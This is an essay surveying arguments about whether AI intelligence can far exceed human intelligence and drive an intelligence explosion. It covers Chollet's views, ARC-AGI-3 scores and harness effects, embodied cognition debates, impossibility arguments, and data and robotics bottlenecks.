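Chollet also pointed to children who grew up in the wild, who he said never acquire language or other human behaviour, even after they return to society. He concluded that human intelligence must come largely from human culture, though he admitted that the evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky compared this to human vision, which does not develop well in a brain that receives no visual input. Light was always there, so evolution had no reason to build a brain that learns to see without it, and likewise no reason to build children who develop without other people. He argued that this describes how humans happen to grow up and does not show what an engineer could build, since engineers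 can use designs that evolution never produced, such as steel bones.

Both arguments matter less for today's language models than they seemed to in 2017. Unlike a feral child, a language model learns from a large part of everything people have written. If Chollet is right that intelligence needs culture, companies can now supply a good deal of it in a few months of training, though text may still leave out something essential.

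He next argued that people with extremely high IQs mostly live ordinary lives. They don't take over the world or solve every great open problem, so he thought that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky himself replied that people differ too little to show what a superhuman brain could do. Even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. To explain why people differ so little, he supposed that a new mental ability needed ten genes, each of which half the population has. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and that person's children would mostly lack the full set, so evolution could hardly favour the ability. Nearly everyone therefore shares the same complex abilities.

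Yudkowsky added that, by the same reasoning, no human could walk on the Moon, because the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets. This defeats Chollet's inference, but it does not show that much greater intelligence would achieve much more. Differences in intelligence between people tell us little about the effects of a much larger difference.

Chollet's last argument was that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do. A gifted person 10,000 years ago spoke one language of perhaps a few thousand words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Progress since then has come mostly from books, tools and other people. Chollet therefore claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and that better brains would not change the pace much.

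Yudkowsky found this startling. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only computers to work with, and guessed that AI progress would speed up about 50-fold. That guess depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which nobody has measured well. Still, Chollet's argument requires a speed-up close to zero, and METR's finding that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic counts against that. The extra labour there came from software, and it helped without any change in the researchers' upbringing or bodies.

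### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet later developed a more precise view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which sought a definition that would let people compare systems with one another and with humans. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. If two programs start with equally little knowledge of a game and reach the same standard, one after ten hours of play and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Skill alone doesn't count as intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough data.

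He no longer treated general intelligence as a contradiction, as he had in the 2017 essay, and described human thinking as general in a limited sense. He thinks this efficiency is already near its upper bound in humans, like a ball that can hardly get rounder.

Towell used Chollet's own theorem to argue against that claim. If no learner is best at every problem, humans can be near the optimum only for the kinds of problem that human evolution tested. Towell's example is working memory. People can hold about seven things in mind at once, and a notebook lets them store 500 variables but not think about all 500 together. Protein folding depends on thousands of parts that all affect each other, and DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded in predicting it after scientists with computers had failed for decades. Towell still agrees with Chollet that humans are close to the bound on learning from few examples,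 partly because people score about 85% on the first version of ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to measure this. That evidence is now weak, because ARC Prize has verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on those puzzles.

For years, Chollet had good evidence that AI lacked the efficiency he was describing. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that language models gave the standard answer to the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, even when someone had changed the puzzle to make that answer wrong. He says that more than 25,000 people work full time finding such failures and writing better answers, which he compares to whack-a-mole.

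He later changed his mind about part of this. In a 2025 talk covered by The Decoder, he described models that keep adapting after training, as they work on each new problem. He credited them with the first significant progress on ARC, where a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 had matched people. He also now expects AGI sooner than he did. One of the most prominent critics of the explosion view therefore thinks AI may match people fairly soon, but still doubts it can go far beyond them.

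### LeCun against Hassabis

The argument about generality became a public quarrel in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people feel general but are highly specialised, and gave chess as proof. "We suck" at it, he said, because human memory is too small to search through many possible moves.

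Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines and could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

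The point about Turing machines is weak. An old laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, and knowing that a machine can compute something in principle leaves open how it could learn to do so and how long that would take. The 747 is much better evidence because it shows that abilities shaped by one set of problems can carry over to very different ones, which is the kind of generality that matters here.

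Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, make his case at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems and don't notice the rest. They say Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only by comparison with other people. They also argue that a system with finite energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, so a specialist should beat a generalist. Their main example is AlphaFold, and they doubt that an AI that also folded laundry would be as good at folding proteins.

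The energy argument works only if every task needs its own share of energy, but tasks overlap. Someone who has learned algebra doesn't have to learn it again for physics, accounting and engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, and warn that it can hurt when they compete for the model's capacity. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. They also grant that large general models often succeed by using different parts of the model for different tasks. Such a model is still a generalist from the user's point of view.

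Their proposal would not prevent an intelligence explosion. They want researchers to aim for AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks humans can't do, and they would measure it by how fast it learns. Since AI research is a task humans can do, an AI that met their definition would satisfy Good's premise about designing machines, whatever one calls it. Even a narrow specialist could start the loop of self-improvement if its speciality were AI research. It could then build other specialists for fields it couldn't handle itself, such as medicine.

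Whether general intelligence exists is also a different question from whether current AI has it. A month after the exchange, Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis said at Davos that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead DeepMind's Gemini program, later told an interviewer that the models' reasoning keeps getting more general, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

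### Do abilities rise together?

If a single ability lies behind success in many fields, a model that is better at mathematics should usually be better at law and coding too. Psychologists have long found a similar pattern in people. Those who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others.

Similarly, AI models that rank high in one field seem to rank high in others. A single score like the Epoch Capabilities Index would be of little use if a model's rank in one field didn't help predict its rank in another. METR's time horizons on software tasks, which are not part of the index, also rise with it.

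The fact that AI models' scores in different fields rise together is weaker evidence for a general ability than it looks. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together, because both increase with age. Each new model usually has more compute and more data in every field than the last, and companies train it on whatever customers will pay for, so its scores could all rise even if no skill helped with any other. A better test would measure transfer, which is the use of a skill learned in one task to do another. A company could train two copies of a model, give one extra training only in mathematics, and see whether that copy also got better at law. If it did, a common ability would be the natural explanation. If it improved only at mathematics, the rising scores would reflect many separate efforts.

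The pattern also has large exceptions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet did badly on simple puzzle games that ordinary people can solve. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating intelligence as one linear quantity for this kind of reason. According to the paper, even a very capable AI will sometimes fail at something obvious. Such a failure alone does not show that the AI lacks outstanding general intelligence, and excellence at one type of task does not show that it can do others.

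Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores across many benchmarks are not enough to show general intelligence. He cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But this is a forecast, and slow adoption could keep the economic effect of even a very general system small for a while. His point about benchmarks is stronger, because developers know what most benchmarks contain and can prepare for them. A fairer test would use problems that are new to the system.

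### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known attempt to do this. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to learn the controls by experimenting, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. The score takes into account how many actions a player needs, so trying every possible move earns little.

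When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. Chollet explained the failure in an interview for Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. He said models rely on memorised patterns and can barely recombine them in new situations, whereas "a human is never lost". He attributed this to how the whole approach works.

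The scores then rose quickly. With the foundation's Standard harness, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and inputs during a task. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used context-management features that OpenAI had designed for it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote itself compact notes, in a kind of algebra, on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. With OpenAI's features, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still learn from fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games, but says Astra has now passed them on this measure.

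This is strong evidence against the explanation Chollet gave in March, at least as a claim about what such models can ever do. An AI without a body or a childhood worked out unfamiliar games with less trial and error than people need. However, OpenAI may have trained the model on many similar games, which Chollet had said would not count as solving ARC-AGI-3 "the right way". The score alone doesn't show whether OpenAI did this.

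Even without such training, using fewer actions does not make Astra more intelligent by Chollet's 2019 definition. That definition takes into account everything a system had learned before the test, and Astra had read far more than any person could. Astra is also far less efficient than people at turning energy into skill, though it is more efficient with actions. ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 on each full run, but it estimates that the electricity a human brain would use on one game costs less than a tenth of a cent.

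Chollet had warned in March, before the scores rose, that even a near-perfect score would not show human-level ability. The games take five or ten minutes and have very simple rules, while a person keeps learning for decades about a far more complicated world. ARC Prize agrees, noting that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### The harness gap

Astra's scores depended far more on its harness than on its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The table shows ARC Prize's results at each effort level.

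| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. It also corrects a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol was tested in the standard harness, so a large part of the difference comes from the harnesses rather than the models.

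The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second also keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one step to the next, and condenses long records so that they still fit. Switching to the second harness had a similar effect on Sol, whose scores tripled, according to OpenAI. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, against the official 30.16%. The company has an interest in reporting a high score, and the comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games.

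Chollet argued that a brain's ability depends on the system around it. The same trained model scored 62.7% or 98.6% at the same effort depending on the software around it, which arguably gives his view some support. Anyone who treats a model's intelligence as a fixed number has to explain that gap.

But the gap barely supports his conclusion. OpenAI's features let the model keep its own thoughts, something the brain does in a person. They didn't give it facts about the games, a teacher or a richer environment to develop in. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% also happened without these features, so better models account for a large part of the progress.

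Chollet expected surroundings to hold intelligence back because a body, an upbringing and a culture take so long to change. A harness is software, though, and a programmer can rewrite it in days. In a further trial in which Astra could run code, ARC Prize watched it write its own tools for each game, including a maze solver, a planner and a program to check its predictions against what happened. If an AI can improve the surroundings its performance depends on, it has another way to improve itself. Its surroundings would slow self-improvement only where they are hard to change, as they are for a robot in a kitchen or a scientist waiting for cells to grow.

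## Does intelligence need a body?

Chollet's octopus story is about a brain in the wrong body, but many psychologists and philosophers make the larger claim that thinking depends on having a body at all. If they are right, an AI in a data centre may lack something that better software and more chips can't supply.

Dove (2021), in *Embodied Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy whose latest revision dates from November 2026, describes a research programme that runs from psychology and neuroscience to robotics. Standard cognitive science treats thinking as computation and the brain as the computer. Researchers in the embodied tradition answer that the body, or its dealings with the environment, contributes to thinking in ways that this picture misses. They make three main claims, and a person can accept any one without the others:

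1. The body shapes which concepts a mind can have.
2. Interaction with the world does the work that cognitive scientists usually assign to internal representations, meaning stored symbols or models that stand for things outside.
3. The body and parts of the environment belong to the mind, and do not merely influence it.

All three claims are about people and animals. The conclusion that an AI without a body will be limited also requires that nothing except a body could serve the same function. Most arguments against disembodied AI go wrong at this step.

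### Swans, fingers and notebooks

The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, by Lawrence Shapiro and Shannon Spaulding, describes experiments on whether thinking uses the brain's systems for perception and movement. Edmiston and Lupyan (2017) asked people whether a swan has a beak, which requires knowing what a swan looks like, and whether it lays eggs, which doesn't. Interfering with people's vision made them worse only at the questions about appearance. So people seem to use their visual system when they think about how things look, even when those things aren't in front of them. Similarly, reading the word "kick" activates the part of the brain that controls kicking.

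The psychologists Mahon and Caramazza object that this activity may be a side effect. The word "kick" could make people think of moving a leg, which activates the motor system, without that movement being part of the word's meaning. However, magnetic stimulation of the motor areas can affect how well people understand such words, which is harder to explain as a side effect. Abstract concepts are another difficulty for embodied cognition, since it is unclear what movement or sensation belongs to "justice".

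Even in its strongest form, the claim implies that a mind with another body would have different concepts, but not worse ones. A critic of AI would have to name a concept that software cannot acquire and a problem that nobody can solve without it. People manage surprisingly well despite such gaps. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox in infancy, became professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured there on optics.

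In one experiment behind the second claim, people wag both index fingers like windscreen wipers, faster and faster. At some speed the fingers switch to moving towards and away from each other. A single equation predicts the switch and the erratic movements just before it, and it has no term for anything the brain represents. The usual objection is that wagging one's fingers barely counts as thinking, so the explanation may not extend to anything harder.

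Andy Clark and David Chalmers illustrate the third claim with a thought experiment. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while his friend Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Robert Rupert replies that the notebook is a useful tool and not part of Otto's mind, just as an axe does not become part of the person who chops down a tree with it.

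Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) applies the puzzle to chatbots. A model on its own doesn't retain what a user told it after the conversation ends, so newer systems save old conversations in a database and search them later. The article asks whether the database is part of the AI's mind, as the notebook may be part of Otto's. The answer hardly matters for forecasting, because the system can use the saved facts either way. If tools do count as parts of a mind, that supports the explosion view, because a programmer can give an AI a new database much faster than anyone can give it a new body.

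Clark and Chalmers's argument also depends on the idea that something counts as part of a mind because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. By that standard, a chip can qualify as easily as a notebook. Shapiro has suggested that this defence fits badly with the rest of the embodied cognition programme, and it gives no reason to think that a mind needs a biological body.

### Brooks's robots

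Rodney Brooks tried to show that the second claim holds in practice. Earlier robots built a model of their surroundings before they acted. Shakey, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, took a picture of the room, turned it into symbols, worked out a plan and moved. Some tasks took it days, and the researchers had to arrange the room carefully so that it could interpret the pictures.

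Brooks, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, blamed the model. AI research had "foundered on the issue of representation", Brooks wrote in the abstract of his best-known paper. His own robots of the late 1980s had no central model at all. He wired their sensors directly to several simple behaviours that ran at the same time. His robot Allen had three of these layers:

- Avoid made it stop and turn when something was in the way.
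- Wander sent it off in a random direction.
- Explore steered it towards a chosen target.

The layers competed for control. If Allen was wandering and came to a chair, Avoid took over until the chair was out of the way. If Allen had a target, Explore suppressed Wander to keep it on course. Allen appeared to be trying to cross the room without hitting the furniture, but no part of its program contained a map of the room or a description of a chair. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at the chair again does not need a stored description, which may be out of date if someone has moved the chair.

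These robots did much better than Shakey. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) reported that they operated without supervision in ordinary offices, and one collected empty soda cans. The approach influenced the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks did not rule out representation completely, though critics often read him that way. A historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later answer that a robot may contain partial models of the world.

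The approach stopped scaling when a task involved something the robot could not sense. The philosopher Mohan Matthen gives the example of an animal that knows the way from A to B and from A to C, and works out how to get from B to C. It has to combine two routes while travelling neither, so it needs some record of how the places relate. Thinking about unicorns is a greater problem for the approach, because there are no unicorns to sense. People may also want to predict what would happen if they sawed through a tree at a certain angle before they do it.

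Brooks's robots showed that much competent behaviour needs no central model, but self-improvement does need one. An AI designing a better AI cannot use the world as a model of the new system, because that system does not exist yet.

Brooks also believed that AI would have to develop in a particular order. According to the University at Buffalo's *Brooks*, a set of course notes on the paper, he regarded sensing and acting as the hard tasks, which constrain the solutions to all the others. He was right that they are hard, but AI learned to write software and prove theorems while robots still struggled with housework, so progress on the other tasks did not depend on solving these first.

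### Bennett's objection to software minds

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett objects to the very concept of intelligent software. Descartes believed that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland. Bennett thinks AI theorists repeat his mistake when they imagine a software mind that controls a hardware body, and he calls this computational dualism. He argues that software is only a way of configuring hardware, so what it does depends on the machine that interprets it. The same string of bits could play chess on one computer and do nothing on another.

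He writes the software as f₁, the interpreter as f₂ and the world as f₃. How well the system does in the world is then

f₃(f₂(f₁)).

Calling the software f₁ superintelligent ignores f₂, the interpreter that runs it. Bennett concludes that such claims are subjective, because they are true with some interpreters and false with others.

His main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and then chooses the action it expects to be most rewarding. Some theorists took AIXI to be the upper limit of intelligence. It prefers explanations that are short when written as computer programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language. This makes little difference for pure prediction, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, but it can be ruinous for an agent that acts. Suppose the language has a very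 short expression for "anything new leads to disaster". The agent never tries anything new, so it never discovers its mistake. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if the people measuring its intelligence use the same language as it does.

This is a serious problem for AIXI, which nobody can build. It is a much smaller problem for forecasts about real systems, because a forecaster can specify the hardware. A claim that a certain model solves certain problems on certain chips is as objective as a claim about a car's top speed. Bennett's point does support naming the whole system, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses also suggests. But Good's original argument was about machines, so this correction does not affect it.

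### How high is Bennett's ceiling?

Bennett also proposes his own upper bound. He defines intelligence as the ability to generalize from few examples, and says the best way to do this is to choose the least specific rule that fits them.

Suppose a robot learns not to touch a hot kitchen stove. It could store the rule as three facts (kitchen stove, hot, don't touch) or as two (hot, don't touch). If its sensors and circuits can register ten facts, in any combination, there are 1,024 possible situations, and each fact in a rule halves the number of situations the rule fits. The three-fact rule fits 128 and the two-fact rule fits 256. Bennett calls the two-fact rule weaker because it sets fewer conditions, and he proves that weaker rules are more likely to work on tasks the robot has not seen. The proof assumes that every possible task is equally likely, which is doubtful for the tasks people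 care about.

The body matters because it determines which facts are available. A robot that cannot sense heat has to learn about the stove, the kettle and the iron one at a time. Bennett's upper bound is a learner that always finds the least specific correct rule and has a body that can register whatever facts the best rules require. Real systems fall short because they can register only finitely many facts, and registering very many would make learning intractable.

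Bennett's argument gives no reason to think this bound is near human level. He doesn't compare it with human ability, and people have finite bodies too, so they also fall short of it by an unknown amount. A machine could detect things that people can't, such as X-rays or the state of every server in a data centre. When he concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised", he is comparing it with theoretical agents like AIXI. An AI could be far more limited than AIXI and still design chips far better than any person.

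### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than Bennett and hold that no computer can ever equal human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming this would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the same core argument.

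By a complex system they mean something like the weather, an economy or a living body. Parts come and go, outside energy keeps the system from settling down, and tiny differences at the start can become huge later. Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, put their case into numbered premises in order to criticise it. As Simon (2024) has it in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the main argument runs roughly as follows:

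1. Computers cannot model some complex systems accurately enough for the purpose at hand.
2. People cope with the world, which is full of such systems.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of those systems accurately enough.
4. So brains are not computers.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that people cope because they are physically coupled to their surroundings, somewhat as a mechanical governor is coupled to a steam engine. The governor keeps the engine at a steady speed without calculating anything. Their theory is therefore related to the second embodied claim.

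Simon accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but argues that the word "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone who had accurate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, the second premise is false, because nobody does that well. People who don't know whether it will rain next month pack both sun cream and an umbrella, most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. If "cope" only means getting by with rules of thumb, people do cope, but the third premise is false, because a computer can follow rules of thumb too.

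Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the brain is itself a complex system, so no computer can emulate it accurately enough. Simon grants that nobody may ever be able to copy a particular brain, just as nobody can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit. But a simulation can produce a typical hurricane, and a computer might likewise produce a mind of human ability without copying anyone's. He compares this with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that people made music with even though it could not reproduce all the fine timing of a human drummer.

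Even if brains are not computers, a computer might do a brain's work better. Chess programs beat every human player, though nobody first modelled a grandmaster's brain. Developers also built language models without starting from a mathematical theory of intelligence, by training networks on examples and testing the results. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about prediction is stronger. A superintelligence probably couldn't predict whether it will rain on a given street a month from now, but people can't either.

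### Borrowed experience

Mathematics and software are good tests of the embodied view, because a system can do both without limbs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved an open mathematical problem, and Claude Opus 4.8 did the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues. Companies had trained both models mainly on text, images and code. If reasoning required a body of one's own, neither model should have been able to do this work.

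Defenders of the embodied view can answer that the models rely on the experience of people who have bodies. Big Think's *How the “mind-body problem” impacts the future of AI* compares AI trained on human thought to a mirror, which reflects a body but doesn't create another one. Schneider, in *Don’t mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, similarly attributes chatbots' talk of an inner life to what they absorbed from people's descriptions of theirs. Science and Culture Today gives a sense of the scale of this reliance, citing an estimate from *The Emergent Mind*, a book by Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, that a language model learns from about a hundred thousand times more text than a person reads in a lifetime.

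This is probably a correct account of where the models got much of their ability, but it leaves critics of the explosion view with little of the argument they need. It implies that somebody once needed a body, not that the machine needs one now. Saunderson similarly relied on other people's experience of light when he taught optics, and his students still learned it.

In mathematics, a model that borrows from human experience can evidently go beyond what people already know, so the reply does not set a limit there. The solution to an open problem is not in the training data, even if the methods are. Software can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, so a model can find out whether a new idea works without further human experience. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without using human games. A limit is more plausible for things that people know but rarely write down, such as how hard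 to grip an egg, and for questions whose answers no computer can check.

*Embodied Cognition and Strong AI* (Shapiro and Bianchini, 2026) raises a different objection, that fluent language does not establish human-like intelligence, which requires meaningful concepts and not just the manipulation of their labels. A model that writes about thirst may not know what thirst is. But an intelligence explosion requires only that AI be good at designing AI. If a system that only manipulates labels designs a better successor, the system's lack of concepts does not make that successor less capable.

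### Feelings and decisions

Some embodied theories are mainly about consciousness. In his latest book, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that a mind emerges only when a living body gives its internal processes urgency and stakes, according to Eagleman's review, *'I feel, therefore I am'* (2026). The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also thinks consciousness requires biology, but he told Nautilus in *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026) that AI systems can be "cognitively extraordinary" without the beginnings of an inner life. Someone could therefore agree with him about consciousness and still expect an intelligence explosion.

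Damasio's earlier work is more relevant to ability. He proposed that patients who lose access to signals from their bodies become worse at making decisions. If so, human reasoning relies on feelings to rank options, and a machine without them might reason endlessly and never choose well. But the patients' brains had developed to use those signals, so losing them would do damage even if another design could work without them. Developers already give AI a rough substitute for feelings when they train it with rewards. Suri and McClelland note that the resulting goals belong largely to the designers. This differs from how people get their goals, but it isn't obviously a handicap in solving a problem that someone else has set.

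### Does a software agent have a body?

When an AI agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, its actions change what it observes next, as Allen's movements did. Oren Etzioni anticipated this in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks from the early 1990s. He argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments, and proposed using operating systems and databases instead. These environments are real in the sense that people use them and the researcher did not invent them for the experiment, and they also make experiments cheaper.

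Whether such an agent is embodied depends on the theory of embodiment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a weak form, in which the brain's representations of the body help with abstract thought and language. Software could contain such representations without having a body. If embodiment requires only a loop of action and feedback, the agent would already be embodied. It would not qualify under theories that tie cognition to the way living things maintain themselves, however well it performed.

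The embodied view therefore has a problem however it defines a body. If using tools counts as having a body, AI companies can supply one in software, and the view implies no special limit on their progress. If only limbs or living tissue count, its defenders have to explain how these help someone write a proof or a computer program, and the evidence from mathematics and software suggests they help little.

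Tool use addresses one complaint about language models. Suri and McClelland point out that models learn passively from text, while people choose what to learn from. An agent can choose which experiment to run and observe the result. But it gets useful feedback only on what its tools can test. It can use a compiler to find out within seconds that a program is broken, but it can't determine with a computer alone whether a new drug works in patients.

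## How much must a machine learn by acting in the world?

Even an AI that needs no body can run out of things to learn from. People learn much of what they know by trying things and seeing what happens, and a company that wants a machine to know the same things may have to collect the results only as fast as they occur. According to this practical form of the embodied view, an AI in a data centre can be intelligent, but progress will be slow and expensive outside a few subjects.

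### The data bottleneck

Those few subjects are the ones where software can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI makes its own training data in them. A model produces many mathematics problems and solutions, a checker removes the wrong ones, and the next model trains on the rest. If the model solves only one hard problem in a hundred, a million attempts still yield 10,000 correct solutions. Without the checker, 99% of the data would be wrong. Companies also build artificial environments, similar to video games, in which a model can act, score points and start again, up to billions of times.

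Most work has no such checker. Nobody can repeat 20 years of running a company a million times and keep the runs that went well. Tom Reed told the publication Transformer that this problem starts within AI research, because designing experiments, choosing promising ideas, running huge computing clusters and making chips all take experience. Much of that knowledge is only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, Reed suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

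Building artificial environments also takes experts. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds them for several leading AI companies. To train a model to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads), his staff need skilled attackers to design the tasks, and the supply of such people is limited. His company sells this expertise, so he has some reason to stress how scarce it is.

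AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses they also use 20% of their compute to generate their own. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects the market to find a way around the data shortage. Companies can hire more attackers and lawyers, but money helps much less when a result takes ten years to arrive.

### Would better learners need less data?

Davidson's main reply is that AI could learn from far fewer examples than it does now. People show that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with many orders of magnitude less driving data than Waymo needed for its robotaxis. An AI that learned this efficiently could train mostly in digital environments, and would need only a small sample of human work to confirm that its way of learning also works outside them.

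The comparison with driving overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because the teenager has already spent 16 years, or roughly 90,000 waking hours, watching things move and steering a body around them. The 20 hours of practice are more like the extra data that a trained model needs for a new job. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that AI now needs less of this extra data, at least in simple games. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still expects developers to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field.

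Efficient learning also reduces only the number of examples an AI needs, not the time each one takes. If a drug trial takes three years, an AI that can learn from one trial instead of a hundred saves a lot of money, but it still waits three years for the result, just as it would if researchers ran the hundred trials side by side. So Davidson's reply works well for skills that need many quick attempts, but poorly for knowledge that depends on a few slow ones.

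Robots are a good test of this dispute because they have to act in the physical world, each attempt takes seconds or minutes, and researchers can count the hours of data that a new skill requires.

### From camera images to movements

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It works roughly as follows:

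1. The developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, which can already recognise a plate.
2. They add recordings of robots carrying out tasks under human control. Training makes the model more likely to produce the recorded movements when it receives the same camera images, joint positions and instruction.
3. At work, the robot gets a general instruction such as "put away the dishes". The model first writes the next small step in words, such as "pick up the plate".
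4. For that step, it starts from random numbers and adjusts them ten times, until they form a short sequence of movements.
5. Simple controllers move the motors towards the target positions, which change 50 times a second.

Each target consists of 18 or 19 numbers, for two arms with grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that goes up and down. If o stands for what the robot observes, L for the general instruction, s for the small step and a for the movements, the model's probabilities split into two parts:

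P(a, s | o, L) = P(s | o, L) × P(a | o, s).

The second part does not contain L. Once the model has chosen "pick up the plate", the movements don't depend on whether the plate is going to the sink or the cupboard. The two parts can therefore learn from different sources. Web data and people's spoken instructions help the model choose the next step, while recordings from other robots, even ones bolted to a laboratory table, help it move.

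### Unfamiliar homes

If robots learn general skills, a robot trained in many homes should do nearly as well in a new home as one trained in that home. It should do much worse if skills are specific to the environment where they were learned.

Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. They trained versions of a model on data from between 3 and 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 other locations did about as well as one trained in the test rooms.

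The researchers also tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data, where they had to put things in drawers, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes, and the robots did them consistently. The score counts completed steps, so putting half the dishes in the sink earns about 50%.

Household data from wheeled robots made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratories and the web. When Black and colleagues removed the data from other robots, performance fell significantly. In this experiment, broad experience could replace training in the test rooms. A version that had trained in those rooms but lacked the other sources did much worse than the full model.

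This counts against the claim that skill is tied to its environment. However, the company tested its own model, and although the homes were new to the robots, the tasks, such as tidying, resembled those in the training data.

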